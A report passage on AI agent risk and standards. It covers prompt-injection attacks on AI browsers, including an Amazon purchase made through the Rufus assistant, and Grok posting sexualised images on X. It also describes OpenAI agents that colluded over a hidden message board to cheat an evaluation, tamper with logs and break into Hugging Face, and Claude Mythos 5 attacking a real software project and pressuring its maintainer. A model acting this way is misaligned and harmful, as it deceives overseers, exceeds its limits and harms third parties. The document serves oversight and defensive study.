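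A company that calls this behaviour intended is claiming that acting across all the user's signed-in accounts is within the product's operating envelope, and that it accepts the remaining risk. That can be defensible, since an agent that could not move between sites would be much less useful. But the user bears most of the loss if the agent obeys an attacker, so the company should state the risk where users will see it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no agent-specific safety evaluations, no outside testing and no benchmark results for Comet, though it rated Comet's autonomy among the highest of the products it covered.

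Zenity's demonstrations are consistent with Anthropic's laboratory figures. Zenity reported them around the time Anthropic published a 1.4% success rate for attacks on its Chrome extension with the best safeguards. At that rate, most injections fail, but a skilled team needs only one to work. The demonstrations also came months before the July 2026 tests of Opus 5, so they don't show whether the newer defences would have stopped the attacks.

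### The end of Atlas

OpenAI closed Atlas four days after Zenity's talk, but the dates don't support a link between the two, because OpenAI had announced the closure almost four weeks before the talk. The help page *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives 9 July 2026 as the planned date for the announcement and 9 August as the browser's last day. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) dates the launch to 21 October 2025, so Atlas lasted less than ten months, not the 20 that SC Media reported.

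OpenAI already had Zenity's private report by then, so security concerns could have influenced the decision. Its stated reason was that it was moving browsing into ChatGPT and Codex. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) called this a reshuffle, because the new desktop app has a browser that can visit sites, log in to accounts and download files, alongside one that runs on OpenAI's servers.

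Atlas has closed, but the same kind of agent still reads untrusted pages while signed in to the user's accounts. OpenAI says Atlas's strengthened protections now extend to browsing in the newer app. Rerunning Zenity's attacks on that app would test this claim. Without such a test, the similarity of the two products is the only reason for someone switching from Atlas to trust its successor.

### Human approval in practice

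Developers often rely on users to stop whatever the filters miss, but asking for approval protects users only if the request shows what will happen. In Zenity's study, an attack on Claude worked even in the mode where the agent asks before acting. SecurityWeek's account suggests that it worked because the decisive step looked harmless.

In the Amazon attack, OpenAI's safeguard stopped Atlas from completing the purchase. The attackers instead had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, which placed the order on the user's card. OpenAI could truthfully have claimed that its agent would not complete a purchase itself, but the user still paid for the attacker's goods. A safety argument that covers only the agent's own actions misses what the agent can get other systems to do. The attack is a small example of interactions with other AI systems, which the EU's Code of Practice lists as a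 source of risk.

Users may pay little attention even to a clear request, as Anthropic found with its coding agent. Users approved 93% of the agent's requests, but that rate doesn't show how many harmful ones got through. If 5 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, for example, the rate would be 93% whether users rejected all 5 along with 65 harmless requests, or approved all 5 and rejected 70 harmless ones. If users pay less attention as requests mount up, adding confirmations to make a product safer may weaken the ones already there.

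Help Net Security reported that Anthropic called approval fatigue "a serious issue" when describing Claude Duet. Duet always asks before making a payment or opening an account, and Anthropic says it will keep adjusting how often the agent asks about other things. Anthropic published no figures on how Duet's users respond to these requests.

A company could measure how well its approval step works by inserting fake harmful requests into real work, as security departments do with fake phishing emails, and counting how many its staff approve. The furniture shop could add an obviously fraudulent refund request to the queue once a week. If staff approved a third of these, the approval step would be stopping about two-thirds of obvious fraud, and probably less of the subtle kind.

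Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* advises users not to rely on permission pop-ups and to keep browser agents out of important accounts such as their main mailbox. Zenity's head of AI security research similarly recommends assuming that somebody will hijack the agent and removing all the access it doesn't need. This advice treats user approval as a useful extra, which fits the evidence better than a safety argument that relies only on an inattentive user to keep an attacker out of the bank account.

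### Grok's images on X

The browser attacks were dangerous because of what the agent could reach. The case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows that risk also depends heavily on where the output goes. Grok has a public account on X, the social network xAI owns. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women and children and asking Grok to undress them or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the resulting images publicly.

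Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the New York Times report *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The surge began after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Researchers could count the images because they were public, so this is one of the few incidents with a known total.

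The Times had two AI models classify 525,000 of the images, and people checked a selection of the results. It estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that also covered men and children, and estimated about 65%, or three million. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 and extrapolated to a total of more than 23,000. Because of sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the group classified every image correctly.

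These percentages describe what Grok posted. They are not an attack success rate, because the number of requests it refused is unknown.

The number of images grew 14-fold within days, and the kind of request changed too. A craze among users had raised both the number of uses and the chance of a dangerous situation in the expected-harm formula. A developer that had measured a low rate of sexual requests in December would have had the wrong figure by January. Some safety arguments depend on the volume or mix of requests, as the furniture shop's did when it assumed 20,000 conversations a month. Such arguments need a limit at which the developer slows the product down or switches part of it off.

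Publication made each image more harmful as well. A person who makes such an image privately may never share it, but Grok showed it to other users, often including the woman in the photograph. Tools for making sexual deepfakes already existed, but the Times's experts considered the spread on X unique in its scale and public nature. In 2023 one of the largest forums for this material hosted 43,000 videos at its peak. Comparing those videos, made over years, with images made in days understates the effort behind each video, but the difference in scale is still striking.

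X first limited image creation to people who paid for certain premium features, which significantly reduced the number of images. It then said that nobody could ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. After that, Grok largely ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The first restriction supports the view that product settings can reduce harm quickly without changing the model, although some of the drop may have come from users losing interest. The leotard images show that a rule based on particular garments can miss similar ones.

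On 22 January, the Times reported that these restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private. British law makes a similar distinction. The regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X because the Online Safety Act covers illegal images that users share with one another. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the Act generally excludes images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. The Act does cover pornographic output, for which the service must check users' ages.

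In an October update, Ofcom said that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had blocked people from using the standalone service to make or view images of real people in revealing clothing. SpaceXAI later stopped UK users from making pornographic images with the service. Ofcom is now deciding whether X broke the law.

The API has received much less scrutiny than X or the app. The Times counted only what Grok's account posted, so its total omits anything made in private or by other companies' products. Neither the newspaper nor Ofcom describes limits on image requests through the API. An API customer would decide for itself whether to publish the images, and a company that built a public image bot could recreate the conditions that existed on X.

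The case also bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model cannot determine whether the person in an intimate image has consented. That was less of an obstacle here, because Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. A better-trained model could have refused those requests. Many other requests left consent unstated, and for those, refusing to sexualise strangers' photographs would have been a more reliable safeguard than judging each case.

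Regulators have concentrated on the decision to combine Grok with X. In January, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the network. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess each year the risks they create. According to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), X published three such reports without mentioning Grok. An assessment of a social network can't be assumed to remain valid after an image generator is added to it, and an assessment of the image generator alone would have been equally incomplete.

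The EU's ban on AI tools for making such images began to apply in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs another rule or should first enforce the ones it already had. The ban may make private use easier to address, but the risk assessment that existing rules already required should have revealed the failure on X.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

All of these products were already in use, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents did serious harm before they had any customers. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skills, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had no part in the test.

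METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

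OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark, The Decoder reported. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored. The damage to Hugging Face is the same either way, but a developer trying to prevent a repeat needs to know the motive, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the one METR describes.

Most of the safeguards described in a system card could not have helped here, because checking customers' identities, suspending accounts and asking users to approve payments only work when there is a customer. During an evaluation, the developer is the user and sets the goal, and hundreds of agents may run without a person watching each one. A safety argument that covers only the period after release leaves this out.

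The break-in also undermines the assumption that agents in separate sandboxes act separately. Shevlane and colleagues had listed planning across many conversations as a feature that developers could limit, and OpenAI had meant to limit it. Multiplying the estimated risk of one agent by 1,200 would not have accounted for an attack that depended on hundreds of agents sharing what they had learned.

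A test result also loses its value as evidence if the model can influence the score. This weakens inability arguments most, because they depend on the model trying its best at the test tasks. An agent that puts its effort into manipulating the scorer isn't doing that, and it may be showing a more dangerous skill than the one under test.

On 19 July, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that thezvi quotes in *AI #195*. When OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, it considered whether a model might alter test results from inside the company, where agents had already tampered with evaluations.

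The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, developers will have a legal reason, not just a safety one, to extend their safety arguments to testing.

### A test with the internet on and the safeguards off

A similar failure occurred in another July test, a few weeks apart and with a different developer and tester. The UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

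The institute tested whether the model attacked because it treated the project as part of the exercise. It replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. A safety argument would therefore have failed here if it relied on the model behaving well once told that real people were involved, or on the model's answers about what is right.

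Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also said more often that they were being tested, which leaves the same doubt as the sandbox results for Mythos 5.2.

The institute had good reasons for its settings. Testing what a thief could do with the model requires removing its filters, and a hacking test without internet access may underestimate a model that would have it in real use. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing models without their safeguards, and the cyber template calls for the best available tools. Following that advice makes the test a more dangerous deployment than most products, before anyone knows how capable the model is.

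Testers can replace the internet with a copy, or allow connections only to machines they own. This protects strangers, but a model can more easily recognise a copy as artificial, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. For a first test of a new model, containment seems more important than realism, because the developer can add realism later, but the maintainer of an unrelated project cannot undo an attack.

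The incident also has some bearing on products. The public version, Fable 5, had strong filters against hacking. A vetted customer who receives Mythos 5 for security work and connects it to the internet is much closer to the institute's setup. Vetting makes it less likely that the customer wants to attack a stranger's software, but it doesn't prevent the model from doing so unprompted. The customer would need the same protections as the tester, including a list of machines the agent may contact, a log the agent cannot edit and a person able to stop it.

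The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. The logs would be more useful if they also recorded how many agents ran without incident, because developers could then estimate incident rates, which field evidence usually lacks.

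## Enterprise standards: what they share with developers' arguments

When a company builds an agent on a developer's model, usually nobody outside the company has tested the agent. The developer's system card covers the developer's own tests, mostly of the model alone or inside the developer's own apps. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, for example, doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves through the API, which the furniture shop would use. The shop also writes its own system prompt, connects its own refund tool and decides which payments its staff must approve.

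Few companies will write their own safety case to fill this gap. Most are more likely to follow a published standard or choose suppliers that do. The main standards for companies that use AI, as of early December 2026, are described below.

| Instrument | Status | Where context enters |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standard, 2023; auditors can certify against it | The organisation's role and its procedures |
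| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary US framework, 2023 | The Map function |
| NIST's tenets for agent identity | Published 27 October 2026; a practice guide is due | The agent's transactions, data and tools |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Version 1.5, May 2026, updated 5 June | Risk factors for each use |
| Five-country guidance on agents | May 2026; the UK added interim advice on 20 August | Permissions and autonomy |

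### Management systems and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its work with AI. The organisation takes context into account when it works out its own role, for example as the maker of an AI system, the provider of a service or a customer. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that frontier AI blurs these roles. Google and Microsoft are both makers and providers, and a customer that trains a model further on its own data partly becomes a maker too.

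Suppose the furniture shop earned its certificate last spring and gave its agent a refund tool in the autumn. A sound management system would require someone to assess the tool before it went live. The certificate is some evidence that the shop has such a procedure, but not of how often the agent gives refunds to customers who lie. The shop could lose money on refunds every day and keep its certificate, as long as it recorded the losses and dealt with them as its procedures require.

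The framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is closer to the individual product. It divides the work into four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (context), Measure (testing) and Manage (decisions about what to do). *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, reproduces NIST's wording. Under Map, an organisation documents the system's intended purposes, the settings in which it will run, its types of user and the assumptions behind its use. The organisation then estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact from evidence such as public incident reports, which is close to the expected-harm formula.

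Under Map, someone at the shop should notice that customers can now make money by deceiving the refund agent, which they couldn't do in the trial. Under Measure, the shop might test the agent with invented stories about broken tables. Under Manage, it would decide whether to go ahead, and would make sure it could switch the agent off. NIST leaves the acceptable level of risk to the organisation, so a shop that tolerates $3,000 of losses a month and one that tolerates $300,000 could both follow the framework. So a supplier's statement that it follows the framework isn't much use to a buyer who doesn't know how much risk the supplier accepts.

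### NIST's work on agents

In February 2026, NIST launched an initiative to support industry standards, open-source protocols and research on AI agents' security and identity, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The October tenets came from a related project, which had received more than 600 responses to a concept paper.

Under NIST's tenets, each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary access that is easy to revoke. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that NIST also wants to keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient" fits the attacks on AI browsers, many of which succeeded because the protection depended on the model's judgement. NIST acknowledges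 that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet.

Eleven days earlier, NIST and two US security agencies had published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. The break-in at Hugging Face would be a control incident under that definition. Zenity's hijacked browsers would not, because the agencies treat actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed.

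The agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their setup. They also advise a structured risk assessment before training runs, evaluations and deployment. Both of July's incidents happened before deployment, a stage that a product's safety argument can easily leave out.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore wrote its framework for companies that deploy AI agents, including agents they buy. The government launched it at Davos on 22 January, according to the digital ministry's release, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), incorporates comments from more than 60 companies.

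IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood, and lists what raises each. Impact is greater if an agent can reach sensitive data, can change records as well as read them, or takes actions that are hard to reverse. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its exposure to outside systems. Version 1.5 added a factor for agents that an outside party provides or operates, because the organisation may see and control less of what they do.

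In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore software company, applied the method when it replaced its IT help desk system with an agent. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer checks a sample of these every two weeks. The agent needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

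A weakness of Dayos's scores is that reversing a password reset doesn't undo the harm it may already have caused. An impostor who obtained one could read a colleague's files for days before a reviewer looked at the ticket. The case study doesn't describe how the agent checks who is asking. The three questions also leave out how likely the agent is to make a mistake, although IMDA counts likelihood as part of the risk.

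### The UK and its allies

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US are more cautious. In joint guidance from May, published by the Australian Signals Directorate, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. On that advice, the shop's original agent might be acceptable, but an agent that pays refunds is doubtful, as are many products already on sale, including those that work in a user's mailbox.

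The five countries recommend testing an agent with different models, tools and degrees of autonomy, and widening its access in stages. In one of their scenarios, a company uses an agent to sort customer support tickets. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool that the company had connected without a proper review, and uses it to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. A test of the support agent alone would probably miss this attack.

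Enterprise standards also call for designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. In 2025, ChatGPT agent only partly met this, because OpenAI wrote the approval policy but relied on the model to recognise when it applied.

The NCSC issued interim advice in August after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice recommends sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and formal guidance will eventually replace it. The controls include denying network access by default, which would have kept Claude Mythos 5 away from a real software project in July unless the testers had deliberately allowed the project's address.

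### Principles Based Assurance

The NCSC has a method for assessing particular products called Principles Based Assurance, which it settled on in a 2021 white paper. RISCS's *Assurance by Principle* (2023), a policy report meant to support the method's introduction, says the aim is to base security decisions on "explicit, goal-based assurance arguments".

The NCSC starts with a principle, such as "Design the product to be usable", and breaks it into claims that would together establish it. An assessor then gathers evidence for or against each claim. Duncan A, the NCSC's technical director for assurance, writes in *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* that if the evidence falls short, the assessor describes the gap as a risk the product hasn't been shown to manage, which customers must then manage themselves. The assessment therefore produces a statement of risk instead of the statement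 of compliance that a traditional assessment would give.

A recent example is a gateway made by FIOR, a British company founded in 2025. The gateway checks each action an agent attempts and blocks those it isn't authorised to take. The security company NCC Group, one of the NCSC's approved test facilities, assessed version 26.2 against 72 claims. In a report dated 9 November 2026, it found none unmet and one in doubt, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*. FIOR says it is the first company of its kind to complete such an assessment publicly.

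The doubtful claim, which falls under the principle of usability, is that people with disabilities can securely install, use and maintain the gateway. FIOR had not convinced the assessors of this. The claim matters for security because an administrator who can't read a warning may leave the gateway badly configured. The assessors recommended finishing the accessibility tests. Meanwhile, a customer could manage the risk by having a second person check the settings.

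In the April 2025 edition of the NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025), 45 of the 70 claims are mainly about how the company develops, distributes and supports its software, rather than about features of the individual product. FIOR's 72 claims may come from a later revision, since the NCSC reviews the list every year. The assessment assumes attackers with commonly available methods and, according to the NCSC, does not cover how well a product does its job.

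So if the furniture shop sent its refund agent's actions through the gateway, it would have evidence that ordinary attackers could not easily take over the gateway. The assessment would not show that the gateway blocks forbidden refunds or that the shop had set the right limits. The findings also apply only to version 26.2, so the shop would lose some of its evidence with the next update, as it would if the model changed.

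Publishing the report still helps buyers. Biometric Update noticed that the report recorded connections from the gateway to a server run by FIOR, although the company says no information leaves the customer's systems. Customers can now ask what those connections carry, which the report doesn't specify.

This method differs from a developer's safety argument in who chooses the claims. OpenAI wrote the three claims about its biology safeguards, while the NCSC wrote most of the claims FIOR had to meet. A common list lets buyers compare products and makes it harder for a company to leave out an awkward subject. The drawback is that nobody will look for a weakness the list omits, although companies with new kinds of product may propose other claims.

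### The refund agent, from risk to decision

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, consulted in 2026 on how banks and other financial firms should adopt AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops the AIUC-1 certification standard for agents, submitted its *Response to Consultation* on 22 July. AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in outside audits and said it had therefore kept its recommendations neutral between vendors.

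AIUC wants a written conclusion about each high-risk deployment of AI. It would identify the system and its operating envelope, the tests, the limitations found, the residual risks, the person accountable for the decision and the changes that would require reassessment. AIUC argues that assessing only the underlying model can't establish that an agent with particular prompts, tools and permissions is under control. Anthropic's browser tests support this, because auto mode affected the results more than the choice of model did.

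The last column below applies the reply's hypothetical refund example to the furniture shop, with invented figures. The shop has now tightened its limits to $50 a refund and ten refunds a day, and staff handle the rest.

| Step | AIUC's example | The furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool | The same |
| Control objective | The agent uses only approved tools, within its authority and transaction limits | One refund tool, with both limits enforced by the payment system |
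| Evidence of the control | Tool settings, limits, records of tool calls and, optionally, human approval | The payment system's settings and a month of records |
| Independent test | An assessor attempts forbidden actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the agent's scope | All 200 attempts to exceed the limits or reach other customers' data fail, but 12 of 100 invented stories about damaged furniture earn a refund |
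| Decision | The institution weighs the findings, fixes, retests, residual risk and conditions | The shop's manager decides |

The limits cap the loss from a sudden theft. An attacker with complete control of the agent could take $500 a day. If staff check the refunds each morning, the attacker might take $1,000 by using up the second day's limit before the check. With the $1,500 that misleading answers cost each month, the total loss would be $2,500, within the shop's limit of $3,000. This calculation doesn't depend on the model behaving well. AIUC similarly suggests that financial firms record the maximum value and speed of an agent's transactions and the time needed to detect and reverse its errors.

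Slow fraud is harder to contain. If dishonest customers obtained one believable $50 refund a day, staff might never notice, and after 30 days the shop would have lost another $1,500, bringing the total to $3,000. Each refund would also meet AIUC's control objective, because the agent used an approved tool, stayed within its limits and left a record. The shop also needs an objective for whether the agent has a good reason to act. Elsewhere in its reply, AIUC recommends monitoring the consequences of an agent's actions, which would cover part of this gap.

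The manager might approve the agent on condition that customers send a photograph of the damage, and suspend it if refunds rise by 50% in a week. In AIUC's example, the institution sets such thresholds, and neither the assessor nor the supplier can decide how much risk it should accept.

AIUC also lists changes that should prompt reassessment, including a new model version, tool, prompt, spending limit or customer group. It generally prefers to retest only what the change affects, if the institution can show the rest is unaffected. If the shop changed models, it would repeat the test with the invented stories but could keep its results on the payment limits. This is more practical than the rule that no evidence transfers between deployments, but it relies on the institution to recognise what a change affects.

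The consultation report suggests in several places that firms log an agent's reasoning. AIUC objects that a model's stated reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, and recommends relying on records of inputs, tool calls, permissions and approvals instead. Developers such as OpenAI do monitor reasoning, which can reveal an attack before the agent acts. This is compatible with AIUC's advice, because an unreliable warning can still help someone stop an attack, while an auditor reconstructing one needs to know what happened.

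### Borrowing or common ancestry

Developers and these standards bodies argue in much the same way. Both state the conditions of use, link claims to evidence, acknowledge the remaining risk and reassess after changes. This similarity doesn't show that either side copied the other.

| Shared feature | Older source | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claims linked to evidence | Safety cases in nuclear power and other industries | Common ancestry |
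| Approval for stated conditions only | Aircraft flight limits; security certificates for one version of a product | Common ancestry |
| Independent challenge and reassessment | Rules for banks' financial models | Common ancestry |
| Tests that draw out an agent's full abilities | Few | Borrowing from AI research |
| Description of an agent's parts | None | Documented borrowing from a developer, among others |

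The NCSC chose its method of claims, arguments and evidence in 2021, three years before the first detailed proposals for frontier AI safety cases, so it could not have borrowed the method from them. Safety engineers already used it. NIST and ISO published their main standards in 2023, the year METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the existing AI risk standards were largely written before frontier AI emerged.

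Much of AIUC's reply would be familiar to banks. In 2011, US regulators told banks to have independent staff challenge their financial models, to validate models bought from vendors, and to check whether new products, clients or market conditions had made a model unsuitable. AIUC also proposes that assessors judge whether controls are suitably designed and operating effectively, the wording used in SOC 2, a common security audit that grew out of accounting. AIUC presents its proposals as an extension of practices already in the consultation report.

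There is also documented borrowing, mostly of technical knowledge. IMDA credits an Anthropic guide and two Singapore government sources for its diagram of an agent's components, and includes a case study with Google on testing agents that operate a computer. The five-country guidance recommends sampling many answers and allowing extra computation to draw out an agent's full range of skills, much as the cyber safety case template does. It also warns that agents may behave differently under evaluation. Both ideas very probably came from AI research, because older security audits had no reason to consider them.

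Frontier developers have in turn borrowed from general risk management. The Berkeley profile openly adapts NIST's framework and a related ISO standard for developers of the largest models, and it keeps NIST's four functions.

### What the standards leave out

The Berkeley profile also adds steps for severe misuse, such as checking whether a model could help somebody make cyber, biological or nuclear weapons, looking for dangerous capabilities, and releasing the model in stages. None of IMDA's five types of risk (erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems) clearly covers a user who wants help with a weapon.

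NIST comes closer to developers' arguments. Its framework says that development and deployment should stop safely if catastrophic risks are present, and its 2024 profile for generative AI includes help with chemical and biological weapons in its list of risks. Neither document has a stage-by-stage threat model like the one OpenAI made for ChatGPT agent.

This division of labour is mostly sensible for the furniture shop, because the shop has no experts on viruses and the developer can run the same biology filters for every customer. But a stranger could reach the model through the shop's chat window, and the developer may depend on the shop to help identify them. An enterprise standard could reasonably require a company to find out which safeguards its supplier expects it to maintain, such as sending safety identifiers. AIUC proposes two complementary layers, better disclosure from developers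 and separate checks by each customer, which would make that easier.

Ziosi and colleagues write that the capability thresholds in developers' frameworks are poorly suited to harms that capability tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. The enterprise standards cover more of these harms. NIST's Map function includes effects on individuals and communities, and IMDA lists unfair decisions in hiring and grants.

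### Where frontier practice and risk standards conflict

Ziosi and colleagues, from Oxford and many other institutions, looked for unsolved problems at each stage of risk management. They concluded that emerging frontier safety practices are "often misaligned with, or may undermine, established risk management frameworks".

The clearest conflict is over how to define acceptable risk. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Both criteria combine likelihood with severity. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which Ziosi and colleagues say capture the possibility of harm but often leave out context, such as who the attackers are. For instance, GPT-5.5's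 High rating was the same on every product surface.

The developers have a reason for this, since nobody can yet measure the yearly probability that a model will help cause a pandemic, whereas aviation regulators have records of many millions of flights. The conflict does show that passing a capability test is different from having an acceptable level of risk, so a company that follows an enterprise standard can't simply enter a passed test in its risk register as evidence that the risk is acceptable.

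Safety standards also usually compare the risk that remains after safeguards with a fixed limit, while many AI developers estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline. Developers choose different baselines, including their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release added 10% to the risk of the one before, every increase might look tolerable, yet the risk would double in about seven releases. Ziosi and colleagues cite the concern that this could create a "boiling frog" effect. European transport rules also compare new systems with existing ones, but require the new ones to be at least as good overall.

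### Auditors for the developers

Outside auditing may soon become more common among the developers themselves. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

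The deadlines are in an awkward order because auditors may be in place a month before the criteria they need. Until the criteria arrive, auditors could check whether each company follows its own safety framework. This would be useful, but as with certifying a management system, a company with weak rules could pass by following them.

The accord's effect will depend on what the minimum standards require. If they cover how developers contain agents during testing, an audit could find the kind of weakness that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. But an audit of internal controls would not cover how a customer has configured the model. The furniture shop could have more confidence in its supplier, but it would still have to test its own refund agent.

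## Certification: the AIUC-1 audit of a single agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which recommended assessments of individual agents to the Financial Stability Board, also sells such an assessment. In July 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Companies whose agents pass receive a certificate to show their customers. The certificate covers one agent or a named set of agents, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so it is the closest equivalent in business software to a developer's safety argument for a product.

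### Who wrote the standard

AIUC raised $15 million at its launch, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. The investors included Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. AIUC's founders came from Anthropic, METR, McKinsey and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit focused on catastrophic AI risks.

Schellman (2026), the first audit firm approved to assess agents against AIUC-1, described AIUC as founded by "experts from Anthropic". AIUC's connection to Anthropic consists of the founders' backgrounds and one investor, so buyers shouldn't read the phrase as an endorsement by Anthropic.

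AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the research organisation MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It also consults a consortium of security executives from large companies. Schellman put the membership at more than 60 in February 2026, and KPMG (2026) put it at more than 250 by August. KPMG, an accounting firm, announced on the same day that it was joining the consortium and that one of its agents had received a certificate. UiPath, which sells automation software, was a founding technical contributor to the standard and received a certificate in March. These companies know how agents fail in practice, but they have a reason to avoid requirements that their own products would not meet.

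### Six domains

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so the number of requirements changes. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* counts 49 in the January 2026 version, and the list in *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, also adds up to 49.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7 | Limit the agent to data relevant to its task and the user's role |
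| Security | 9 | Detect prompt injections and respond to them |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful and off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent unauthorised tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Guard against misuse for cyberattacks |

The largest domain, Accountability, consists mostly of policies, plans and records. Some requirements, such as setting criteria for choosing a cloud provider, would make sense for most business software. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium, that every requirement addresses a risk that agents create or greatly increase.

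Under five of the 49 requirements, in Safety and Reliability, the company must bring in outside testers at least every three months. The tests cover harmful answers, off-topic answers, other high-risk outputs, invented facts and unauthorised tool calls. These five requirements do the most to distinguish AIUC-1 from a management-system standard.

Some requirements are mandatory and others optional, and some apply only to agents with particular abilities. The January revision added controls for agents that speak, and in July AIUC added requirements for agents that write code, covering leaked credentials and insecure generated code. A coding agent may read a file that contains a database password and copy it into a public project, where anyone can use it. It may also write a login page with a flaw that an attacker later finds. An agent that only answers questions about deliveries can do neither,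 so testing it for these failures would waste money.

This arrangement depends on an accurate list of the agent's tools. If the delivery agent later gains the ability to run code, the requirements chosen for it no longer fit.

### One certification, from scope to retest

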